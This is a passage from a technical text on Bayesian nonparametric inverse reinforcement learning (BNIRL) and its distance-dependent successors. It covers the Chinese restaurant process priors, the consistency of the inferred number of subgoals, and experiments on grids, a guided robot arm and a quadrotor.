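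The theorem's limit is also taken as the number of iterations over a fixed recording goes to infinity, not as the amount of data grows. So the theorem does not imply that a longer demonstration brings the answer closer to the truth, and it does not give a sufficient number of iterations.

The assumption that the model generated the data is also strong. It requires the right values of β and η, and a prior that includes the true subgoals. If the true subgoal is an unvisited cell, its prior probability is zero, so inference will never find it, however many iterations it runs. Even the artificial demonstrators in the experiments violate the assumption, since they don't choose their subgoals by the seating rule.

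### Three experiments on a grid

Michini and How tested BNIRL on a 20 by 20 grid with walls. The agent could move in eight directions or stay still. A move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise in an adjacent one. The demonstrator always chose the best action for its true reward. The score was the number of recorded moves that differed from the best action under the learned reward, averaged over 25 runs.

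In the first experiment, the demonstrator headed for three subgoals in turn, at (10, 12), (2, 17) and (2, 2). The number of mispredicted moves reached its minimum after about 40 iterations. After 100 iterations, the best answer contained the three correct cells, but the grouping of some ambiguous moves had not yet settled. This result is still useful for a robot that needs only the subgoal locations.

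However, the assumptions partly explain why the inferred subgoals are three exact cells. Šošić and colleagues later analysed the same task with their own model, which uses the normalised likelihood. The posterior for one of their three subgoals covered a fairly large area above a wall, because the agent had walked round the right-hand end of the wall and a subgoal anywhere in that area could have made it do so. Restricting the candidates to visited cells removes most of this uncertainty without adding evidence about the demonstrator.

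In the second experiment, which had a single true reward, BNIRL did as well as the three methods it was compared with. One was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and the other two assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Of these two, Abbeel and Ng's method searches for a reward whose best plan gives feature totals similar to those of the demonstrator's behaviour, while maximum margin planning searches for one that keeps the difference between predicted and observed actions small. All the methods reached their final score within 20 iterations except Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which took about 100.

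Michini and How also published run times for this experiment, and Michini added the number of iterations to convergence and the totals:

| Method | Set-up (s) | Per iteration (s) | Iterations | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNIRL | 15.3 | 0.21 | 10 | 17.4 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.42 | 1.65 | 10 | 16.9 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.41 | 1.16 | 20 | 23.6 |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 0.56 | 3.27 | 105 | 344 |

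BNIRL does its planning during set-up, while the other methods plan again at every iteration. Over n iterations, BNIRL takes 15.3 + 0.21n seconds and Abbeel and Ng's method takes 0.42 + 1.65n. These times are equal at n = 10.3, so BNIRL is faster if both methods run for at least 11 iterations. Both needed ten, so BNIRL finished about half a second later.

Michini says he chose an example where the two totals would be similar, so that readers could compare the set-up time with the time per iteration. The programs were also not optimised for speed, so the table illustrates a trade-off but doesn't show which method is generally faster. If the demonstrator had visited twice as many different cells, the set-up would take about 31 seconds and the break-even point would move to 21 iterations. Michini therefore expects BNIRL to do best with short demonstrations that contain many subgoals, and worse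 with a lot of data about a single goal. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise lists long trajectories and large state spaces as a computational weakness of the method.

In the third experiment, the loop, the demonstrator made five circuits from (10, 1) to (19, 9), (10, 17), (2, 9) and back to (10, 1). Each of the four subgoals was also a landmark, so the methods that needed features had the distance to every subgoal. Even so, none of the three competitors settled on a reward that predicted the moves well. Both versions of BNIRL, with state subgoals and with feature subgoals, performed almost as well as before, and their best answers contained the four true subgoals.

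The loop shows that BNIRL can find a correct list of subgoals without being given its length. It is weaker evidence that BNIRL is better than the other methods. Michini and How generated the data from subgoals, and they acknowledge that the competitors could handle the loop if someone divided the demonstrations by hand or gave them a more complex reward. The score probably also favours BNIRL. To predict a recorded move, BNIRL presumably uses the subgoal to which it assigned that move, and that assignment already took the demonstrator's action into account. A model with a separate subgoal for every step could get a perfect score this way without learning anything useful. The recovered subgoals are therefore better evidence than the low number of mispredicted moves.

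### Counting the groups

In the first and third experiments, BNIRL found as many subgoals as the demonstrator had. In closely related models, though, the inferred number of groups can be wrong however much data there is. Miller and Harrison (2013) proved this in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* for Dirichlet process mixtures, which, like BNIRL, use a CRP to divide the data into groups and give each group its own parameters. Biologists had been using these mixtures to estimate how many distinct populations a sample of animals came from.

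Miller and Harrison prove that if the data come from a fixed number of sources, the posterior probability of that number does not converge to 1 as the amount of data grows. In their simulation with four sources, typical samples contained four large groups and a few tiny ones.

This happens because the CRP favors uneven group sizes. If it divides 75 moves into two groups, sizes of 1 and 74 are 19 times as probable as sizes of 37 and 38. A single item therefore always has a reasonable chance of splitting off.

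The theorem does not cover BNIRL directly, because it assumes that each group's parameters come from a continuous range, while BNIRL's subgoals come from a finite list. But the same kind of counting works here. Suppose N moves all head for one subgoal, and N is large enough to leave no doubt about its location. Under the CRP, splitting off one particular move is η/(N − 1) times as probable as keeping everything in one group. Since any of the N moves could be the one split off, all these splits together are about η times as probable as the single group. This ratio stays about the same for longer demonstrations, because each split becomes less probable but there are more possible splits.

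The likelihood doesn't solve the problem either. Let p be the probability of an action under the common subgoal, and m its probability averaged over all candidate subgoals. Putting one move in its own group multiplies the likelihood by about m/p. If the demonstrator chooses actions by the softmax, each action occurs with probability p, so the expected value of m/p is the sum of p × m/p = m over all actions, which is 1. With η = 1, "one group" and "one group and a single stray move" are therefore about equally probable, even for a very long demonstration. If the demonstrator only takes good actions, with p = 0.8 and m = 0.4 for instance, the grouping with a stray move is half as probable as the single group, however long the demonstration is.

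This is compatible with the correct numbers in Michini and How's experiments, because they reported the most probable answer instead of the probability of each number of groups. With 75 moves, p = 0.8, m = 0.4 and η = 1, an answer with one particular stray is less than a hundredth as probable as the answer with a single group. The best sample will therefore usually have no strays, though a large share of the others will have at least one. Measuring the uncertainty about the number of groups requires all the samples, and that uncertainty never goes away.

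Miller and Harrison regard this as the result of misusing Dirichlet process mixtures to count groups, not as a defect of the mixtures, which can be excellent for estimating the overall distribution of the data. The same distinction applies to BNIRL. A stray group containing one move hardly changes the overall description of the demonstrator's behaviour, but a robot that visits every subgoal in turn may make a needless detour because of it.

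One common remedy is to ignore very small groups. Miller and Harrison leave open whether this gives the right number in the long run. In a demonstration, it could also remove a real but short stage, such as a single step aside to press a button. Another remedy is to replace the CRP with a model that has an explicit prior on the number of sources. This can give the right number with enough data, but only if the rest of the model is correct, and Miller and Harrison expect the estimates to be much worse if it isn't. A person who cuts corners, or prefers wide passages to narrow ones, does not follow the softmax for any list of subgoals, and a flexible model may fit these habits by adding subgoals.

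One could also give η a prior and learn it from the data. Miller and Harrison proved their result only for a fixed η, though they conjectured that the problem could persist when η is not fixed. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalises their theorem. However, *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) proves that with a prior on η, the posterior can converge to the right number of groups. For BNIRL with a fixed η, large groups that recur across samples and across several values of η are more reliable than the exact number of groups.

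## Distance-dependent priors: dividing a demonstration by place or by time

A robot with a list of subgoals still needs to know which one to pursue from its current position. BNIRL's model provides no sensible way to infer this, which Šošić and colleagues regard as its central limitation. They attribute the problem to exchangeability, which also makes the Chinese restaurant process easy to sample from.

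Suppose that BNIRL has found all the subgoals and assigned every recorded move correctly, and we want to predict the action a* in a new state s*. Let z* be the unknown group of that move. We average over the possible groups, then use the fact that in BNIRL an assignment depends only on the other assignments:

P(a* | s*, data) = Σ_k P(z* = k | s*, data) π(a* | s*, g_k)

= Σ_k P(z* = k | z) π(a* | s*, g_k).

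The seating rule gives P(z* = k | z) = n_k/(N + η) for a group that contains n_k of the N recorded moves, and η/(N + η) for a new group. These probabilities do not depend on the new state, so the predicted subgoal depends only on how often the demonstrator pursued each subgoal.

The round trip through the nine-cell room has two moves towards the top left corner, four towards the bottom right, two towards the top right and four back to the bottom left. With η = 1, the model gives each of the two bottom corners a probability of 4/13 of being the agent's current subgoal, wherever the agent is. Even when the agent has just left the bottom right corner and is one step below the top right, the probability that it is heading for the top right is only 2/13.

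Michini and How proposed a rule for choosing a subgoal in a new state. It adds up the joint probabilities of each group with every possible action, then picks the group with the largest total. But the action probabilities under any subgoal add up to one, so each total equals the group's CRP probability. The rule therefore picks the largest group in every state.

Michini and How count the independence from order as an advantage, because the result doesn't depend on where a demonstration starts and a task that ends where it began needs no special treatment. Ignoring order is reasonable if one only wants a list of important places, but it discards evidence about which steps belong together. Under the CRP, dividing a ten-step walk into its first and second halves is no more probable than separating the odd-numbered steps from the even-numbered ones, even though the second grouping requires nine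 changes of subgoal. The likelihood doesn't help much, since it scores each move separately. As a result, BNIRL often can't tell a mistake from a real change of plan.

### Visiting the subgoals in order

One repair leaves BNIRL unchanged and adds a second stage. Michini and How suggest using the subgoals as waypoints and visiting them in the demonstrator's order. According to Šošić and colleagues, Michini and others developed this method fully in a 2015 paper, as a way to turn the subgoals into options. Each option follows the best policy for its subgoal. The demonstrated order and the distances between states and subgoals determine where the option may start and where it ends. In his thesis, Michini also values options because a robot can refine them by further learning.

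The waypoint method handles the round trip without extra states. When the agent crosses the centre, it continues with its current option, so it goes down on its first pass and left on its second.

One of the four objections Šošić and colleagues raise is that the waypoint method considers the order of events too late, after BNIRL has already grouped the moves without regard to when they happened. A few noisy steps can therefore get their own subgoal, which the method then adds to the robot's route.

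The method also needs a distance between states. This is easy to define for positions on a floor, but a state can describe any situation, such as the settings of a machine, and BNIRL does not provide a distance for these cases.

There may also be no single order to follow. If one person fetches the post and then waters the plants, and another does the same jobs in reverse, their recordings share two subgoals but not the order. A collection of state-action pairs without recording times has no order.

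An order of visits makes sense only if the demonstrator reached the subgoals or came close to them. Restricting candidate subgoals to visited states ensures this, but it can force the model to use more groups than the task needs.

Most of these objections don't apply when a teacher records one complete run of a physical task, because the run includes every subgoal in a single order and distances are easy to measure. Only the sensitivity to noise remains, and reducing it requires changing the prior.

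### Linking customers to each other

Blei and Frazier (2009), in *Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes*, developed a prior for data in which neighbours tend to belong together, such as news articles from the same week. In their distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process (ddCRP), each customer chooses another customer to sit with instead of choosing a table. If c_i is the choice of customer i, then

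P(c_i = j) ∝ f(d_ij) for j ≠ i, and P(c_i = i) ∝ ν.

Here d_ij is the distance between customers i and j, and the decay function f converts it into a weight that never increases with distance. A larger self-link weight ν makes customers more likely to link to themselves. Each customer chooses a link independently of the others. Two customers share a table if a chain of links connects them, regardless of the links' direction, so the tables are the connected components of the network of links.

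The distance can be almost anything. *Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023) mentions time differences and straight-line distances between points in space. Blei and Frazier give several decay functions. One is a window, which allows links only up to a certain distance. Another is the exponential decay e^(−d/a), which permits longer links when a is larger.

Take three moves recorded one second apart, with ν = 1 and a decay function that is 1/2 at one second and 1/4 at two. Move 1 then links to itself with probability 4/7, to move 2 with probability 2/7 and to move 3 with probability 1/7. Adding up all 27 combinations of links gives the following probabilities, beside those of the ordinary CRP with η = 1:

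| Partition | ddCRP | CRP |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| {2, 3}, {1} | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The probability that all three moves belong together is nearly the same under both priors, as is the probability that all three are separate. The priors differ on the partition in which the demonstrator drops a subgoal for one move and then resumes it. The ddCRP makes this partition less than half as probable as a single change of subgoal.

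The ordinary CRP is a special case of the ddCRP in which customers can link only to those who arrived before them and f is 1 at every distance. A new customer then has n equally weighted possible links to a table of n people, which gives the ordinary CRP seating rule with ν in place of η.

The ddCRP lacks a convenient property of the CRP that Blei and Frazier call marginal invariance. Removing a customer from an ordinary CRP does not change the probabilities for the others. In the example above, moves 1 and 3 share a group with probability 0.43 if move 2 is in the recording, but only 0.36 if it isn't, because move 2 can link them indirectly. Blei and Frazier argue that this dependence is sometimes desirable. Two people with a common friend are more likely to share tastes than two people without one, even if nobody knows the friend's tastes. For a recorded movement, though, it means that the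 sampling rate affects the prior, even when the extra samples add no information about the movement.

The original tests of the ddCRP measured how well each model predicted the held-out last 250 of 2,777 *New York Times* articles from a single month. The ddCRP did better than the ordinary CRP in almost all settings. News stories come in bursts, so this result supports using such a prior where neighbouring items belong together, but it doesn't show whether demonstrations are like that.

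### When two groups merge

Šošić and colleagues built two successors to BNIRL on the ddCRP. Both use the normalised likelihood, and both sample links instead of group assignments.

The Gibbs sampler removes one link at a time and draws a new one. Removing a link may split a group in two, and the new link may join two groups. To decide whether a merger is worthwhile, the sampler compares how well one shared subgoal explains the moves with how well two separate subgoals do. For a group A, let

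L(A) = Σ_g P(g) ∏_{i in A} π(a_i | s_i, g).

This is the probability of all the actions in A, averaged over the candidate subgoals. A self-link then has weight ν, a link within the same group has weight f(d), and a link that joins groups A and B has weight

f(d) × L(A ∪ B) / (L(A) L(B)).

Suppose there are two equally likely subgoals, the door and the window. The moves in A have probability 0.5 under the door and 0.01 under the window, so L(A) is the average, 0.255. If the moves in B have probability 0.4 under the door and 0.01 under the window, L(B) is 0.205. For the merged group, we multiply the probabilities under each subgoal and then average, so L(A ∪ B) = (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.01)/2, or about 0.100. The merge ratio is 0.100/(0.255 × 0.205), about 1.9.

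If the probability of B is instead 0.01 given the door and 0.4 given the window, L(B) is unchanged, but L(A ∪ B) falls to 0.0045. The ratio is now about 0.09, because no single subgoal explains both groups well.

Suppose an item can link to itself with ν = 1, to another item in A with f = 0.5, or to B with f = 0.5. Under the prior alone, a draw would link it to B 25 per cent of the time. This rises to 39 per cent if both groups point to the door, and falls to 3 per cent if B points to the window.

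The ratio also depends on the number of candidate subgoals. With two equally likely candidates it can't exceed 2, but with 75 it can reach 75. As in BNIRL, every extra group draws its own subgoal from the list, so a long list makes duplicate subgoals less likely even if ν stays the same.

Sampling links also makes it easier to merge groups. BNIRL reassigns one recorded step at a time, so joining two groups of ten that share a subgoal takes at least ten draws, while a single new link can join them. Blei and Frazier ran each kind of sampler 100 times on an ordinary CRP model of text and found that the traditional one was much more likely to get stuck in a mediocre solution.

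### One subgoal for each state

ddBNIRL-S divides a task by place. Its customers are the states, including those the demonstrator never visited, and every state belongs to a group with one subgoal. If the demonstrator passes through a state twice, both moves from that state must therefore share a subgoal.

Šošić and colleagues first consider an intermediate version in which the states are the customers of an ordinary CRP. This keeps the assignments consistent at visited states but, for the same reason as BNIRL, gives no useful information about unvisited ones. With a ddCRP, an unvisited state tends to join the group of the states around it and so takes on their subgoal.

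Distance needs a definition that also works for states without coordinates. The researchers define the distance from state i to state j as the expected number of steps an agent needs to get from i to j by the best route. Two cells on either side of a wall can then be far apart, even if they are neighbours on the map. The distance can also depend on direction, as with a one-way door. The model of how actions change the state determines these distances, so nobody has to design them by hand.

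Computing these distances takes one additional calculation for each target state. If the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the target, its expected total reward is minus the expected travel time. Šošić and colleagues note that the best policies are already available from the planning stage, which is true if every state is a candidate subgoal. If only the visited states are candidates, the program still has to find policies for reaching the others.

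A prior that favours short links assumes that the demonstrator approaches each subgoal from one region. Many tasks don't work like that. A person may return to the same sink from several parts of a kitchen. The researchers therefore add a constant offset κ to the decay function:

f(Δ) = (1 − κ) f̄(Δ) + κ,

where f̄ falls to zero with distance and κ lies between 0 and 1. Distant regions can now link directly and share a subgoal. This also helps with the agent who gets distracted on the way to a distant goal and then resumes the trip.

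An offset κ that works on a small grid can scatter links across a large one. With 400 cells and κ = 0.01, a link to any particular distant cell is improbable, but the offsets for the other 399 cells add up to about 4, or four times a self-link weight of 1. The researchers suggest choosing the scale of the decay from the quantiles of the distances in the task.

To predict an action in a new state, ddBNIRL-S draws many samples of the links, each of which defines a partition, and averages their predictions. For each sample, it finds the group that contains the new state, computes the probability of each subgoal given the recorded moves in that group, and averages the action probabilities over subgoals using these probabilities as weights. If the new state belongs to a group that goes right with probability 0.8 in three samples out of four, and to a group that goes right with probability 0.1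 in the fourth, the predicted probability of "right" is 0.625. Sampling is unavoidable because, even for a task with only 100 states, the exact average would run over 100¹⁰⁰ combinations of links.

If a state is often assigned to a group without any recorded moves, the model relies on the prior over subgoals. Its prediction then becomes vague instead of confidently wrong, which is a useful warning when data are scarce.

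Šošić and colleagues also removed the need to record actions. If the data contain only the sequence of states, the sampler can treat each action as another unknown. It draws an action in proportion to both how likely the action was to produce the next state and how well it fits the other moves in its group. This requires knowing how actions change the state, as does the rest of the method.

### One subgoal for each moment

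The second successor, ddBNIRL-T, divides the recording by time. Its customers are the recorded moves, as in BNIRL, and the distance between two moves is the difference between their recording times. The prior favours a demonstrator who keeps the same subgoal for a while. A move in the centre of the nine-cell room can belong to one group on the first pass and another on the second, because the passes happen at different times.

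Apart from the likelihood, BNIRL is the special case of ddBNIRL-T in which the distance in time doesn't matter. The offset κ also works here and lets the demonstrator return to an earlier subgoal after doing something else.

The temporal model explains a recording well, but it is harder to use for a new run. It produces a separate policy for each phase of the demonstration, so a robot has to know which phase it is in to choose the right one. The original recording times can't be used to work this out if the robot moves faster than the demonstrator or starts halfway through. Models with a hidden variable for the active goal, covered in the chapter on demonstrators whose goals switch, include probabilities for moving from one phase to the next. Šošić and colleagues prefer not to estimate these probabilities, which keeps their model smaller but leaves open how the robot should choose a phase.

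### Can the same state call for different actions?

The choice between the two models depends on whether the right action in a state can change over time. If it can't, ddBNIRL-S is better because it pools all the evidence about each state and gives a single policy for the whole task. If the demonstrator passes through the same state with different intentions, ddBNIRL-T is needed because ddBNIRL-S must treat some of the correct moves as mistakes.

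The demonstrator's goal can change even when the right action in each cell stays the same. On a ring-shaped route, the demonstrator heads for one corner after another, but the right action is always to go clockwise. As the earlier example of a loop showed, no reward on the cells alone can single out this direction, but ddBNIRL-S can represent it by assigning a different subgoal to each stretch of the ring. The method fails only when the route crosses itself and the demonstrator leaves the crossing in a different direction the second time.

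Šošić and colleagues give two reasons why a rational, fully informed agent in an unchanging environment might act differently in the same state. Either its reward has changed, or its decisions depend on something that the state leaves out. If someone in a hallway turns left when hungry and right when tired, an observer who records only their position will see inconsistent behaviour. The observer can use the temporal model, ddBNIRL-T, without changing the state, or can add hunger to the state and use ddBNIRL-S, but only if hunger was measured.

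Both models work on the three-subgoal grid task from the 2012 paper, because the demonstrator's path doesn't require different actions in the same state. The spatial model finds three regions and combines them into one policy, while the temporal model finds three phases with a policy for each. Both divide the demonstration more smoothly than BNIRL does.

The researchers also say that ddBNIRL-S can reproduce any fixed rule from states to actions that is optimal for some reward, because in the extreme case every state could have its own subgoal. They give an intuitive argument instead of a proof. The claim holds if moves never fail, since the subgoal can be the next state, but it isn't quite right when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one action leads to room X with probability 0.7, another leads to room Y with probability 0.7, and both otherwise lead to a cellar. A third action leads to X or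 Y with probability 0.5 each. The agent cannot leave any of these places. If X and Y are equally good and the cellar is worse, the third action is best, but no single subgoal favours it. A subgoal in X favours the first action, one in Y favours the second, and one in the cellar favours the first two equally. A subgoal at the starting point makes all three equal, because the agent never comes back.

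### Tests on random decision processes

Agents that hedge between several good outcomes are a fair test for subgoal methods, and Šošić and colleagues included many of them in their main simulation. They generated random decision processes with 100 states and 10 actions. Each action led to a few random states with random probabilities, so the states had no spatial layout and only travel times could determine which were near each other. They gave some states random rewards between 0 and 1, varying the number of rewarded states from a few to many, and left the rest at zero.

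The demonstrator maximised this single reward with γ = 0.9, but picked a random suboptimal action one time in ten. Each algorithm received trajectories of ten steps, without the actions, and produced a policy for all 100 states. The score was the policy's loss in value compared with the optimal policy, as a proportion of the optimal value, averaged over 100 runs. Unlike the count of mispredicted moves in the 2012 experiments, this score also measures behaviour in states that the demonstrator never visited.

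There were five competitors:

- Abbeel and Ng's method, which also took part in the 2012 tests.
- Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the demonstrator's feature totals while assuming as little else as possible.
- Bayesian policy recognition, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that learns a policy without inferring any goals.
- BNIRL in its original form.
- BNIRL-EXT, a version of BNIRL that the researchers made for this comparison. After BNIRL has found its subgoals, it gives each state the subgoal of the nearest recorded move.

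With few rewarded states, all the subgoal methods clearly beat the other three, even with very little data. This setting suits them because an agent with only a few rewarded states to reach behaves much like an agent with subgoals. With many rewarded states, BNIRL and BNIRL-EXT performed much worse, but the spatial model ddBNIRL-S did not and still outperformed the other methods.

The dense case is more informative because its data violate the subgoal assumption. The demonstrator was weighing many rewards of different sizes, yet the model still predicted its behaviour well. Evidently, a flexible set of local subgoals can approximate a policy that didn't come from subgoals. This makes ddBNIRL-S more useful for prediction, but a good prediction is therefore only weak evidence that the demonstrator had those subgoals in mind.

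Šošić and colleagues included BNIRL-EXT to measure how much it helps to use distances during inference rather than afterwards. ddBNIRL-S was clearly better, which supports their criticism that the waypoint method uses the context too late. But the comparison probably overstates the gain. ddBNIRL-S also uses the normalised likelihood, while BNIRL-EXT takes its subgoals from BNIRL, which does not, so part of the difference may come from the likelihood. Testing a version of BNIRL-EXT with the normalised likelihood would have separated the two effects.

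The demonstrator in these tests also followed a fixed policy, which is exactly what ddBNIRL-S assumes. The simulation therefore says nothing about changing intentions.

### A robot arm moved by hand

For those, the researchers used recordings from a lightweight KUKA robot arm that a person guided by hand through a series of movements. The arm has seven joints, but the analysis used only the horizontal position of its tip. The researchers kept five samples per second, divided the work surface into small squares and rounded each movement to one of eight compass directions. They also reused the simple grid model of how actions change the state, partly to test whether the method could tolerate a wrong model.

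One task, "Cycle", consists of visiting several marked positions and returning to the start, much like the loop in the 2012 experiments. The researchers gave ddBNIRL-S four recordings of the task on a grid of 18 by 24 squares, each two centimetres wide. The model divided the surface into regions that matched the stages of the task, and its policy produced smooth movement around the cycle.

There were no recordings from the middle of the cycle. The policy still gave a most probable direction for every square there, which could mislead a robot that relied on it, but the averaged prediction showed high uncertainty in exactly that area. The researchers needed two samplers for these results. They gradually forced one towards the most probable partitions to get a clear picture of the regions, and left the other unmodified to measure the uncertainty.

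They then compared ddBNIRL-T with BNIRL on eight recordings, this time with squares one centimetre wide. Some movements never crossed their own path, while others crossed it a few times. The hardest were two long recordings of a flower shape with many overlapping strokes. The person moved at constant speed in one and alternated speed between strokes in the other.

The researchers divided all the recordings into segments by hand and took the end of each segment as its true subgoal. They measured the distance between the inferred and labelled subgoals at every moment, then took the median over each recording. The median error of ddBNIRL-T was on average more than 70 per cent lower than that of BNIRL, and for most recordings it was about the width of one square.

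This is a large improvement on real data, but it is measured by the median error. Both models made much larger errors around the moments when the subgoal changed. The researchers attribute these to somewhat subjective labels at those points, and some errors at the start and end to recordings that didn't begin and end with the task. They argue that the median is more realistic because it ignores such outliers, but it would also ignore real errors at the same moments. If the error were one centimetre for 60 per cent of a recording and 15 centimetres for the rest, the median would still be one centimetre. The result shows that ddBNIRL-T usually finds the right subgoal in the middle of a phase. It is less informative about how well the model detects when one phase ends and the next begins, which a robot also has to do.

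The labels may also favour the temporal model a little, because a person who cuts a recording into consecutive segments already assumes that each subgoal lasts for a while, as ddBNIRL-T does. The candidate subgoals were only the visited squares, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can locate a subgoal that the demonstrator never reached. The new likelihood may again account for part of the improvement. The prior's contribution is easiest to see in the divisions themselves, because BNIRL's are visibly more fragmented.

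### Asking for the next demonstration

A learner can also use the uncertainty of its predictions to choose which demonstrations to request, by requesting the demonstrator's action in the state where its prediction is least certain. This is called active learning.

Šošić and colleagues tried three measures of uncertainty. The first is entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over all actions. The second is the probability that the most likely action is wrong. The third is the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely actions, where a smaller margin means more uncertainty. These measures can rank states differently. Suppose the model gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each in one state, and in another gives one action 0.4 and three others 0.2 each. A learner that uses the margin will ask about the first state, where two actions are tied, but a learner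 that uses either of the other measures will ask about the second.

The researchers returned to the random decision processes and started each run with a single state-action pair. The learner then requested one action at a time, and the demonstrator again answered wrongly ten per cent of the time. Over 200 runs, learning was clearly faster with any of the three measures than with states chosen at random.

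The test assumes that the learner can put the demonstrator in any state. This may be realistic for a computer simulation or a robot arm that a person moves by hand, but it would be difficult for a skidding car. Random questions are also an easy baseline to beat, so the experiment shows that the model's uncertainty is informative, but not that it is more informative than the uncertainty of other Bayesian methods.

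### What the extra structure costs

Like BNIRL, both models solve the planning problem for every candidate subgoal before sampling. Sampling takes more computation than in BNIRL because the merge ratio averages over all the candidates instead of using each group's current subgoal.

Šošić and colleagues estimate that the work for one sweep is proportional to the product of the numbers of candidates, recorded moves, groups and links. For a recording of 75 moves with 75 candidates and four groups, ddBNIRL-T has 75 links, which gives a product of about 1.7 million. For the same recording on a grid of 400 cells, ddBNIRL-S has 400 links, which gives 9 million. Doubling both the length of the recording and the number of different states it visits multiplies the work by eight for the temporal model and by four for the spatial one.

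A program can use less computation than this estimate if it stores the probability of each group's moves under every candidate subgoal. It can then combine two groups by multiplying their stored probabilities for each subgoal, without going through the moves again, so the number of groups has little effect on the amount of computation.

The spatial model also needs a link for every state and a distance for every pair of states, so its requirements grow with the size of the environment, not the length of the demonstration. An environment with 400 cells needs 160,000 distances, and one with a million cells needs a trillion. In BNIRL the number of planning problems depends only on the demonstration, and ddBNIRL-S gives up part of that advantage to make predictions for every state.

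Both models also require a finite list of states and actions. For the robot arm, someone had to choose the width of the squares. Halving the width gives four times as many states, and because the ddCRP lacks marginal invariance, the additional states change the probability that two places share a subgoal. Rescaling the decay function can compensate for the larger number of steps between places, but not necessarily for the additional states through which they can be linked.

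The links would work just as well between points in a continuous space, but the likelihood is hard to compute there because it needs the optimal Q-values for every candidate subgoal. Šošić and colleagues expect the approximations developed for BNIRL to work for their models too, but they left that comparison to future work.

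## Continuous states and the flying and driving experiments

BNIRL and both of its 2018 successors have to plan for every candidate subgoal, and value iteration can do this only for a finite set of states. Positions, angles and speeds vary continuously, so using value iteration would require dividing the state space into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

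Michini's example is a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, that moves in a vertical plane. Its state has six numbers: two for position, one for tilt, and the rate of change of each. A grid with steps of one centimetre, one centimetre per second and 1/32 of a full turn needs more than ten billion states to cover a square metre. At eight bytes per value, one table of values would fill 80 gigabytes, and BNIRL would need a table for each candidate subgoal.

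### Planning only near the demonstration

Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP) plans for a large state space without visiting all of it. Michini's version starts with the demonstrated states and every state reachable from them in one move. It runs value iteration on this set for one candidate subgoal, then simulates an agent that starts in a demonstrated state and always takes the action that looks best so far. It adds the states the agent visits, and their neighbours, to the set and runs value iteration again. It stops when a simulation adds no new states. The likelihood is still the softmax, but the Q-values are computed only on the sampled states.

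The test used grids of 100 to a million cells, with demonstrations between random pairs of cells. It compared BNIRL with Abbeel and Ng's method, running each once with full value iteration and once with RTDP. On small grids, RTDP's simulations made it slower than full value iteration, but beyond about 1,000 cells it was roughly ten times as fast, and the number of mispredicted moves rose only slightly. Michini left out full value iteration on a million cells because it would have taken weeks.

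RTDP sped up both methods, so its benefit is not specific to subgoals. The fastest version was BNIRL with RTDP on 25 processor cores, and its speed came partly from the extra cores. BNIRL can use them easily because all its candidate rewards are known in advance, so it can plan for them in parallel. In Abbeel and Ng's method, each new reward depends on the previous plan, so the plans must be computed one after another.

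The approximation can miss routes far from the demonstration. If the demonstrator takes a long detour, the sampled states cover the detour and its edges, but they leave out a shortcut a few cells further away unless a simulation happens to step towards it. The model then treats the detour as the best route rather than a mistake. The experiment hardly tested this, because its demonstrations came from a controller that headed greedily for its goal. RTDP also needs discrete states, so it makes large grids manageable but still requires a grid.

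### Comparing actions with a controller

Michini, How and Cutler (2013), in *Scalable reward learning from demonstration*, changed BNIRL so that it needs neither an optimal value function nor a division of the space into cells. The thesis describes how this works under the name "action comparison". Many robots already have a controller, a program that computes the next command for reaching a given target. Let a_g(s) be the command it would give in state s if the target were g. The likelihood is then

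P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β ‖a − a_g(s)‖),

where the bars stand for the distance between the two actions. A subgoal explains an action well if the controller would have done nearly the same. Michini used about the simplest controller possible, one that commands a velocity pointing straight from s to g.

For example, a person walks east at one metre per second, and the controller commands the same speed towards a target. If the target is due east, the two velocities agree and the exponential is 1. If the target is ten degrees off, the velocities differ by 0.17 metres per second, and with β = 10 the exponential falls to 0.17. If the target is due north, the exponential is less than one millionth.

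The scale of this distance matters, although Michini says it doesn't because the sampler normalises the probabilities. Normalising cancels a constant in front of the exponential, but not one inside it. If someone recorded the same walk in centimetres per second and kept β at 10, the target ten degrees off would have a score of less than 1 in 10⁷⁵. So β has to suit the units, much as it has to suit the size of the reward C in the softmax.

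The printed formula for the controller fixes the direction of the command but not its speed, which also matters. Many controllers command a higher speed when the target is further away. If the controller commands half a metre per second for every metre of distance, a walking speed of one metre per second fits a target two metres ahead perfectly. For a target ten metres ahead, the controller would command five metres per second, so that target explains the walk badly even if the person is going there. To avoid this, the program has to adjust the commanded speed to the walker's.

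The biggest loss is planning. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (Willibald and Lee, 2025) illustrates a case in which an obstacle blocks the direct way to a subgoal, so the best first step leads away from the subgoal. The paper uses this example to criticize methods that group movements by direction, but a straight-line controller has the same weakness, because the step is counted as evidence against the true subgoal. A better controller would fix this, but a controller that can get around any obstacle is a planner.

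Michini first tried action comparison on recordings of people crossing a busy atrium at the University of Edinburgh. He used 1,000 position-velocity pairs from people who came in at one corner and mostly went to one of four places. After about 400 rounds of sampling, BNIRL had a subgoal at each of the four places. It also had a fifth in another corner, which he attributes to noise in the velocities.

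These people weren't demonstrating anything, so the result suggests that the method can work with ordinary behaviour and a crude controller. However, the task was easy, because the four destinations are visible from where the paths end, and clustering the end points might also have found them. Michini did not run any other method on these data.

### A quadrotor carried by hand

The flying experiments took place in an indoor test hall at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a system of cameras tracks vehicles. A person carried a switched-off quadrotor while the system recorded its position and velocity 20 times a second. BNIRL with action comparison reduced the path to four subgoals, one at each corner. A quadrotor then flew to them in order, and its plotted path stayed close to the person's.

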